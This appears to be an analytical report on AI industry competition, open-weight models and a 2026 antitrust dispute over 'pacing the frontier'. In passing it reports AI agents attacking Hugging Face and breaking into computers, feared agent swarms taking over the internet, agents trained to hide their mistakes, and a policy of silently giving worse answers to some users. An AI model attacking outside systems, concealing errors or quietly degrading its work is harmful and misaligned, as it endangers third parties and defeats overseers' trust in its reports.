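In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi likes this but sees two problems. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice. More seriously, Anthropic has to stay near the front of the capabilities race to attract those candidates, which pushes other companies to go faster.

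### Whether customers punish unsafe products

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the calls for a slowdown without endorsing them. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a developer that ignores this will fall behind. He compared AI developers to carmakers, which can refuse to sell a faster model until it is safe and still keep making better cars.

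Writing for the Civitas Institute, a think tank at the University of Texas, Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that competition rewards safety if customers understand the risks and can choose among models that differ in safety, capability and price. He thinks the first condition is getting easier to meet as developers disclose more, partly because of laws such as SB 53. As an example of customers weighing safety, he suggests that business leaders may adopt xAI's Grok more slowly than a comparable version of ChatGPT because they think Grok is riskier. He thinks the second condition is far from met because OpenAI has about 60 per cent of the market for consumer AI services. He would therefore help new developers by opening up public data, funding shared research and building public computing centres.

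Frazier's historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He blames Western Union's dominance for poor American telegraph service in the 1880s, and contrasts it with a more competitive Europe. A twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, while a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States, about three times as much per word. But Britain had nationalised its inland telegraphs in 1870, so the cheap English service came from a public monopoly. The comparison gives reason to distrust an unregulated private monopoly, and supporters of a public frontier project could use it as easily as Frazier does.

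He concedes that more frontier developers may make the worst cases more likely, including loss of control and theft of model weights. He accepts that risk because he thinks concentration is certain to cause stagnation. This is a judgement about the size of the two harms, and a reader who fears extinction more than stagnation will reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

Customers also put the least pressure on developers to be safe when the harm falls on other people, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Zuckerberg's car buyer cares about the brakes because she will be in the car, but she has much less reason to care about the exhaust. Studies of other industries suggest that this difference matters.

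### Emissions tests and nuclear reactors

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied what happens when customers want less safety than the law requires. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and drivers choose the garage. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while a lenient pass harms mainly the people who breathe the exhaust. The state also restricts what garages can charge, so they cannot easily compete on price.

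The researchers analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the car, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages appeared to use leniency to win their first customers, which supports the suspicion of late entrants better than the safety grades do. Garages don't choose their locations at random, but with so many tests the researchers could compare similar cars.

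Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no such decline in safety when American nuclear reactors were sold to independent companies, and on some measures safety improved. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to these companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at the others, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation.

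The results differ mainly because reactor owners made money by running safely, while New York garages made money by being lenient. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly has no electricity to sell, so an owner paid at market prices loses money at once, while a regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers. Federal inspectors also supervised every reactor, whoever owned it. In New York, the garages did the inspections themselves, and their customers could take their business elsewhere.

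AI companies face both kinds of incentive. A business that uses an AI agent wants one that won't delete its files, so the developer gains from preventing such accidents, just as a reactor's owner gains from avoiding shutdowns. But the same business may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests and works longer without supervision, even if this puts outsiders at risk. In that case the developer is in a similar position to the garage, especially since the developer usually runs the decisive safety tests itself.

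Outside auditors would not remove the problem if developers could choose and pay them, because an auditor that failed too many models might lose its clients. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. Its outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income.

The nuclear result is encouraging for people who want to keep several frontier developers and supervise them strictly, but it has limits. Some of the buyers came to own many reactors, so the sales increased both competition in electricity and the concentration of reactor ownership. Hausman's measures also cover fairly ordinary events. None of the reactors melted down, and her data would probably not have shown a change in the annual chance of a meltdown from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Advocates concerned about AI catastrophes worry about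 that kind of change.

### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody has observed how the same AI developers would behave with fewer rivals. The number of language-model developers rose steeply after 2024, but in those years models also became far more capable, governments passed new laws and agents began breaking into outside computers. Any of these changes could have affected how carefully the companies worked. Comparing developers with one another does not help much because they all face roughly the same competitors, so the AI industry has no equivalent of the unsold reactors that Hausman could use as a comparison group.

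Researchers could compare how long a developer tests a model when a rival has just released a better one with how long it tests at other times. If several companies regularly tested for less time after a rival's release, competition would be the most likely cause. The companies would have to publish when each test began and ended and which problems they had left unsolved. Even then, the study would measure the effect of having a close rival, which could be as strong with two developers as with ten.

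A merger between two frontier developers would more directly test the effect of having fewer developers. But the merged company would also have more money, chips and staff than either had before, so if it became more careful, nobody could be sure that the loss of a rival was the reason.

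## The dispute over open weights and dispersed power, 2023 to 2026

A developer can give up some of its power without waiting for a regulator or a court by publishing its model's weights. Because nobody can take the weights back, a small company that uses them is protected from a supplier that might cut it off, but the developer also cannot stop criminals from using the model. Dispersing power and preventing misuse therefore conflict more directly over open weights than over licences, where careful drafting can spare small companies.

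### What changes when a developer publishes weights

A company that rents a closed model depends on a supplier who can raise the price, change the terms or close the account. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, cites an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objected more to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make this decision than to the decision itself.

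A company that has downloaded the weights avoids this risk because it can keep the same model for as long as it likes, train it further on its own data, and move it between cloud providers. Several providers can sell access to the same model, so none of them can charge much more than the model costs to run. The company also doesn't have to pay for the original training, which is often the largest obstacle to entering the market.

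The safety argument against open weights starts from the fact that a developer who publishes them can no longer watch for misuse, block users or correct a fault for everybody at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, explains that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, at minimal cost. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests may miss the damage. Licences offer little protection either. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

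The unilateralist's curse is also most severe with open weights. If ten developers could publish a dangerous model and nine decide against it, the tenth can still make it permanently available to everyone.

### Early positions, 2023 and 2024

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out much of the case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought the risks of publishing some future models might outweigh the benefits, and looked for other ways to get those benefits. For example, developers could give outside researchers supervised access, release a model in stages, share profits, and let the public influence important decisions. These measures spread knowledge, money and influence, but a company that wanted to build a competing product would still need the developer's permission.

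In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked critics to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If a model explains how to write a fraudulent email, for instance, the question is how much it helps a criminal who can already write one. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. They also valued open models for letting more people decide what a model should be allowed to do.

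Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator in July 2024 that open-weight models could promote competition. FTC staff had been more guarded a year earlier, warning that a company might use openness to attract customers and close its products later. Customers could keep the old weights, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In its report, published at the end of July 2024, the department advised the government not to restrict them for the time being, but to collect evidence about the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. This was reasonable while open models were fairly weak, but it assumes that officials will notice the danger in time. Özcan and colleagues warn that officials may recognise a dangerous model only after it has been published and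 misused.

### The letters of July 2026

The dispute reached a critical point over Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model surprised Silicon Valley by performing nearly as well as the best American models even though anyone could download it. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

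On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose such a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). He shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions that the government might justify on safety grounds.

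The signatories used anti-monopoly arguments throughout. They wrote that open weights keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also argued that concentration is a safety problem, because if most of the economy relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and outsiders may be unable to detect its faults. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company.

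Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all signed the letter, so the companies that anti-monopoly campaigners most often accuse of concentrating power were now warning against it. Self-interest partly explains this. Nvidia sells chips to whoever trains or runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Özcan and colleagues mention that a company may release a model to increase demand for its other products. Self-interest explains less about why Google and OpenAI signed, a little later, because they sell closed models. However, the letter did not commit any of the companies to publishing a model.

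Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so it would make no difference whether it published the weights.

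Amodei's other fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue goals of their own. He accepted that open models may be more dangerous in these respects. But stopping legitimate American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists, and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He asked for three measures instead:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
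- acting against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of somebody else's
- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

All three measures would probably help Anthropic commercially, whatever Amodei's motives. Chinese developers, which are among its cheapest competitors, would have fewer chips and less access to the outputs of American models. The tests would also be harder for open models to pass, for reasons that apply to tiered release too.

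The two documents disagree most sharply about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For software it often might, because a company that finds a flaw can repair it and send customers the fix within days. Amodei doubts that biology works this way. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when the emergency response is well run. Giving everybody the same model would then help the attacker first. Somebody could consistently favour publishing a model good at finding software flaws and oppose publishing one good at virology, although many general-purpose models may be good at both.

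### Whether hardware concentrates power anyway

In August the argument moved from safety to power. The investor Gavin Baker, whose firm had signed the July letter, said on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Baker's account was second-hand, and Anthropic called it nonsense. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, used the occasion to repeat his charge of regulatory capture.

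*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes Amodei's long reply on X on 15 August, in which he rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He thinks AI concentrates power because of scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers use more computing power. In his view, publishing the weights helps somewhat but moves power towards "those with the most compute and chips", who are roughly the frontier developers and perhaps their hardware suppliers. He would rather constrain the developers through fair institutions, which he compared to courts that protect weak people better than a mob does.

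His argument is easier to judge one layer of the industry at a time.

| Layer | Where power sits now | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other suppliers | Nothing directly, and wider use of AI may increase demand for chips |
| Training | A few frontier developers | Other developers can build on a published model, but training a new frontier model costs as much as before |
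| Serving, or running models for customers | The developers and the largest cloud companies | Any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model |
| Applications | Developers that also sell finished products, and firms that rent their models | Any company can build a product without the developer's permission |

Open weights therefore disperse power most in applications and a good deal in serving, but little in training and almost not at all in chips. Publishing a model's weights does not make data centres cheaper to build. In August 2025 Huang put the cost of one that uses a gigawatt of power at $50 billion to $60 billion, with well over half going to Nvidia.

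But Amodei's argument applies mainly to companies that want to serve a mass market. Suppose a strong open model runs on a server with eight chips, each of which rents for $2 an hour. The server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. It has far too little computing power to replace ChatGPT, but a hospital that owns no data centre could rent it to analyse its own records without depending on OpenAI.

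A criminal group could also afford the same server. A hardware shortage limits the benefits of open weights for competition much more than it limits misuse, because a rival to OpenAI needs enough chips to serve millions of customers, while an attacker may need only a few. This difference is a stronger argument for caution than Amodei's point about concentration.

Sacks answered that Amodei wants to keep frontier AI from spreading because it is so powerful, whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". He also predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Kahn replied that food safety rules have not stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Restaurants are a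 poor comparison because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model. Sacks's answer is also incomplete, because a start-up that avoided the approval queue would still need to get chips.

The July letter briefly asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. Konwinski goes further and proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not argue for unconditional openness. His precedent is the internet, where engineers chose open protocols and nobody needed a telephone company's permission to start a business. He concedes that the commons would have a smaller budget than the largest private laboratories, so it would add a new centre of expertise but not an equal rival to the frontier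 companies.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Amodei's claim that AI concentrates power by its nature resembles an older argument about natural monopolies. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Railways are a familiar example, because a second track between two towns is expensive and may carry no additional passengers.

The law professor Tejas Narechania applied this idea to machine learning in 2022. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per question falls as a developer gains customers. A popular developer also collects more data from its users, which can improve the model and attract more users. Narechania and another law professor, Ganesh Sitaraman, later suggested remedies that included regulating AI developers like utilities, funding competitors and creating a public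 alternative.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree with the diagnosis. Both are safety advocates with ties to the Center for AI Safety, which warns of catastrophic risk from AI, but they do not share the anti-monopoly movement's main complaint. They argue that training costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of answering ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion.

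With those figures, one developer could serve the market for $6 billion, while two developers that each paid for training would spend $7 billion between them. One is still cheaper, as the definition of natural monopoly requires, but an extra 17 per cent is unlikely to keep a rival out. Higher fixed costs change the result. If each developer spent $5 billion on research, failed experiments and training, one developer would spend $10 billion in total and two would spend $15 billion, more than the $13 billion in revenue.

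Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers are losing money, and attribute the losses mostly to research and growth rather than to old models that failed to recoup their costs. But developers must pay for research every year to stay at the frontier, which makes it a fixed cost of competing. Their comparison probably understates that cost.

Goldstein and Salib's best evidence concerns developers slightly behind the frontier. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though this excluded the research behind the low cost. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given capability every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer with a much smaller budget can be only somewhat behind.

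Goldstein and Salib describe matching the best model six months late as cheap, but better methods alone would not reduce the cost enough. If those methods halve costs every eight months, a $1 billion model still costs about $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years. The rest of the saving has to come from accepting a slightly weaker model or from distillation. Anthropic's statement says distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. If that is right, some cheap competitors depend on the leaders' own models, and a crackdown on distillation would weaken the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on. The signatories of the July letter defended distillation as an ordinary technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

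Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data protects the leading developers. Developers now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and training too much on users' preferences can make a model flatter people instead of helping them. They admit that user data could matter again when models learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's. Building thousands of realistic practice problems is also expensive, so reinforcement learning may replace an advantage in data with another fixed cost.

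Recent measurements support their picture of close competition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap has not clearly narrowed or widened. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the true lag nearly eight months. However, private tests may exaggerate the gap when an outside provider runs the open model badly.

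The top position on Epoch AI's index has also changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This turnover shows strong rivalry, but it does not show that power is dispersed, because a handful of companies can trade the lead among themselves for years. Goldstein and Salib name only four with a plausible claim to the best model in recent years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

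Safety advocates see a short lag between closed and open models as a problem as well as a sign of healthy competition. If a closed developer finds that its new model can break into computers and restricts access to it, defenders may have only about four months before anyone can download something similar. A developer that pauses for longer than that may find that free models have caught up with its own. The 2013 race model implies that competition this close discourages precautions. Open weights could also reduce the number of frontier developers, because customers who can soon get a similar model free may not pay enough to fund the next training run.

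Some anti-monopoly worries would remain even in a competitive market, as Goldstein and Salib's own forecast shows. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and a profit margin of about 1 per cent. None could overcharge its customers, but together they would have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy, and Goldstein and Salib expect that such companies could still be immensely powerful. Their essay also excludes chips and cloud computing, markets they accept look substantially more concentrated. Their view of the market for models can therefore be correct even if Amodei is right about where power will accumulate.

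### Releasing models according to tested risk

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Experts would test each advanced model against specific threats, such as help with making a chemical weapon, and the results would determine how widely the developer could share it. They finished their report in July 2025, so its examples predate Kimi K3, but the proposal does not depend on those examples.

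Most models would remain open. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights to researchers whose credentials it had checked, as some biomedical databases do with sensitive records. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could experiment with the model but not download it. The Centre for Future Generations accepts in its report that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

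This arrangement would protect science much better than it would protect competition. A university can learn a good deal from a model in a sandbox, but a start-up cannot sell a product that customers may use only in a sandbox. The proposal removes the main commercial benefit of open weights for models above the threshold. Almost nobody in this dispute wants to restrict models below it, since Amodei also supports open models without dangerous capabilities.

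A single test for open and closed models would also affect them differently. If a test showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a closed developer could filter dangerous requests, monitor its users and perhaps still release the model safely. An open developer would have to withhold the weights, because users can remove filters. Amodei's proposal could therefore become a ban on the most capable open models, though it would not ban open models as a category.

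The effect would grow over time, even if nobody tightened the rule. Suppose open models reach the threshold four months after closed ones and have to stop there, while closed models continue to improve. A year later the gap would be 16 months, and companies that depend on open weights would keep falling further behind.

Developers could avoid this if they learned to build safeguards that still work after a model is published. Özcan and colleagues discuss models that resist tampering and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge while leaving useful abilities intact, and consider both methods promising but immature. Anthropic mentions its research with AE Studio on training models in separable parts. Better defences could also help. If hospitals could detect and treat a new virus within days, governments might safely allow open models that would be too dangerous now.

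Foreign releases make the threshold harder to defend. Once a Chinese developer has published a model with some dangerous ability, an American model with the same ability adds little risk, and banning it mostly harms American competitors. But if every country reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all, much as a careless rival can under OpenAI's April 2025 policy. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons.

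### Who would choose the threshold

Asawa and Gonzalez call the choice between unsafe AI and consolidated power a false one. Their remedy focuses mainly on expertise, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Legislators who want advice therefore have to ask the firms they mean to regulate. Those companies also decide what outside testers may examine and how much they may publish.

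Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions that do frontier research, train scientists and advise governments. Trusted researchers could examine a model's inner workings in a secure setting, and the developer could not choose them or withdraw their access. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with patents, which give inventors temporary protection in exchange for publishing how their inventions work, and with medicine, where a company develops a drug but does not approve it alone. Their proposal is linked to the others, since they thank Konwinski for commenting on their drafts.

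They are right that the choice is false when it comes to knowledge. A government can learn how dangerous a model is without letting everybody download it, and a university can study it without relying on the developer's account. But the institutions would eventually have to advise on a model that could help both a thousand start-ups and a few terrorists. Better evidence would narrow the disagreement about how likely an attack is, but it would not settle how much risk is worth accepting for a less concentrated industry.

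Independent experts would still improve on the present arrangement. Closed developers gain from a low threshold, which keeps strong free models off the market, while open developers and chip sellers gain from a high one, so neither group should set it. The institutions would need to be independent of both, but Asawa and Gonzalez expect industry to provide some of the money and computing power, and a company that pays for the laboratory may expect sympathetic treatment.

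## The request for an antitrust waiver, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to let rival developers hold safety discussions that antitrust law might forbid. Researchers had written about such permission for years before this request from a leading company. Within a week, the chair of the FTC had voiced suspicion and four consumers had sued.

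### What Amodei wanted

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it was.

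His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

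Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. It needed nobody's permission, because letting inspectors in doesn't involve an agreement with rivals. Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from negotiating with one another either. But Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging". According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies or at least make them possible. Officials would not have to take part, but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

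The waiver was a stopgap. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to set a pace, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But legislation is slow, and he wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

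The idea already had some support inside the industry. Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a letter that employees of AI companies had published in July. Within hours of his essay appearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, which became important when lawyers called the replies an agreement.

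### The suspicion that incumbents were protecting themselves

Three days after the essay appeared, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC said he was suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, accused the incumbents of trying to shape the rules, and David Sacks had been making a similar charge against Anthropic since at least October 2025. The American Conservative called the plan a cartel that would benefit Anthropic at the expense of newer companies and perhaps open models.

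A waiver alone would be a poor way to keep newcomers out. Suppose the leading developers agreed to work at half speed for a year, while a start-up one year behind them continued at full speed. The start-up would cut their lead to six months. Cartels in other industries have the same problem, because holding back production leaves customers for others to serve. The leaders would need to slow the start-up too, and a law with high compliance costs could do that. Ferguson's objection to the waiver and such a law together is therefore more persuasive than an objection to the waiver alone. The objection is weaker against a law that exempts companies behind the frontier, because they could keep catching up while the leaders slowed down.

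Dave Karpf was more concerned about who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and wrote that a handful of unrestrained companies chasing customers and investors would likely lead to the worst outcomes. But he doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Someone who shares his view could accept every danger Amodei described and still refuse the waiver, because it would give more discretion to the companies that created the danger.

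### Whether existing law is enough

OpenAI did not act as though it needed a waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks that developers have more room for joint safety work than the quarrel suggested. He points to several existing routes, which differ in legal protection and official oversight.

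The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of antitrust experts with a wide range of political views and published their anonymous answers on 17 November. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many would have welcomed guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle the safety problems under current law. Another wanted the Justice Department and the FTC to answer companies' enquiries promptly. A third worried that new technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas an agency can easily amend or withdraw its guidance. Among the dissenters, one thought explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance, to avoid a slippery slope. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

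The panel's results fit the wider reaction in Washington. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted the proposal. However, the panel was not a poll of the profession, and the Chamber represents businesses.

These answers are convincing for shared warnings and joint tests, which current law protects fairly well, but less convincing for an agreement on pace. Agency guidance could explain when the government would sue, but it could not stop a customer from suing. If the companies want to discuss a joint limit on pace, existing law gives them less room than OpenAI's confidence implied.

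### Talks under public control

Hanley and Rao (2026) wrote from an anti-monopoly perspective in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly on 7 October. They called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They did not oppose all talks between rivals, however, and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

Amodei and critics who want public control disagree about the government's role during the talks. Amodei would have let officials grant permission and stay away. Public control would require at least an official who attends, an agenda that excludes prices and customers, and a record that outsiders can inspect. The official could stop two companies that were discussing a dangerous test result from going on to discuss when each planned to release its next product. But if the official knew little about AI, the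 companies could still decide which limits counted as necessary for safety.

In September 2026, the Trump administration was an unlikely supervisor for the talks. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute about military uses of its models, and the company was challenging the blacklisting in court. Officials might refuse to supervise the talks, or might use the role to punish a company they disliked.

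Opposition to the waiver crossed party lines. Ferguson is a Republican, and The American Conservative, on the right, and Washington Monthly, on the left, also opposed it. However, the opponents disagreed about what should happen instead and, like the alliance against Big Tech, about the future of the market. The American Conservative warned that regulation would strangle new companies, while Hanley and Rao sought a way to organise the talks.

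### A conversation or a limit

Amodei described the waiver as covering "safety conversations", while Miller described it as allowing rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Both descriptions fit the essay's plan for cooperation, which includes common standards and limits on progress, but they could lead to very different exemptions.

Suppose a developer discovers that a training method makes its agents hide their mistakes, and tells its rivals. Each company can change its own training, and none has promised to sell less or later. Customers lose nothing directly and may get a more reliable product. If the developers instead agree not to release a stronger model before June, every customer has to wait, including those who would have switched to whichever company released first.

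As with joint testing, companies that learn each other's plans can slow down without promising anything. The waiver could exclude release dates and training schedules, but companies need those facts to set a common pace. An exemption narrow enough to reassure most competition lawyers might therefore allow useful cooperation on safety but not the slowdown that Amodei wanted.

Amodei's wording did little to reassure them. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the race models, the point of cooperating is that a careful company no longer loses business to a careless one. A competition lawyer would see this as the harm, because customers normally punish a slow company by leaving it, and they cannot do so if its rivals have all agreed to be slow.

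Defenders of the waiver can reply that preventing a catastrophe protects competition. If a swarm of agents disabled the internet, companies would have no market left to compete in, so a short restraint now might preserve far more competition later. This argument is stronger than asking a court to sacrifice competition for safety, because it weighs competition lost now against competition preserved later. It still depends on estimates of how likely the catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, and the companies would supply much of the evidence. One of the Chamber's experts warned that if courts began to excuse restraints for reasons other than competition, they might go on to excuse them for many other social and economic aims.

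### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the essay. *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as AI users from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying users of these products in the country. They argue that a slowdown makes a subscription worth less. As Stan explains, they want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction.

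The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted by CBS News. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if the most powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. His case against the companies combines the safety advocates' fear with the anti-monopoly movement's suspicion. An injunction would forbid an agreement but could not make Congress pass safety rules, so if the plaintiffs won, the companies might race one another without any.

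The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Its evidence consists of press reports and executives' own public statements, which the plaintiffs arrange as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation:

| Date | Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei proposes coordination and says that some conversations would need a waiver | The offer, and proof that he knew of the legal risk |
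| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis respond favourably | The acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an exemption or legislation | Proof of intent to go ahead regardless |
| 15 September | Lehane says that OpenAI has been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | The confirmation |

To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained competition, and that this harmed subscribers. The public statements may not be enough to prove an agreement. Altman's most specific promise was about evaluators, and a company can give evaluators access without slowing down. Musk's three-word statement didn't commit him to anything specific. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that rivals were in private contact. But the talks began before the essay, and he said only that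 their purpose was to work together to put safety first. The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, so they would have to explain how earlier talks about safety became an agreement about pace.

Proving a loss could be even harder. Anthropic released a new Claude model later in September, and Google released several versions of Gemini 4 that autumn. Subscribers would have to show that, without an agreement, they would have received even better models, or the same ones sooner. OpenAI suspended some training in August, before the essay, and its 11-day stop followed an accident. Either could have happened without any understanding between rivals.

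Even a weak case could cost the companies enough to worry them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illegal slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million people. They would lose $120 million over a year, and triple damages would be $360 million.

US law generally allows competitors to petition the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. That protects the request for a waiver, but not a private agreement made while the companies wait for an answer. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's question about the law as evidence that he knew coordination was risky. If courts accept this reasoning, a company's lawyers may advise its executives to discuss safety with rivals quietly or not at all. Openness would still benefit everyone else, since a public proposal gives regulators and customers a chance to object before it takes effect.

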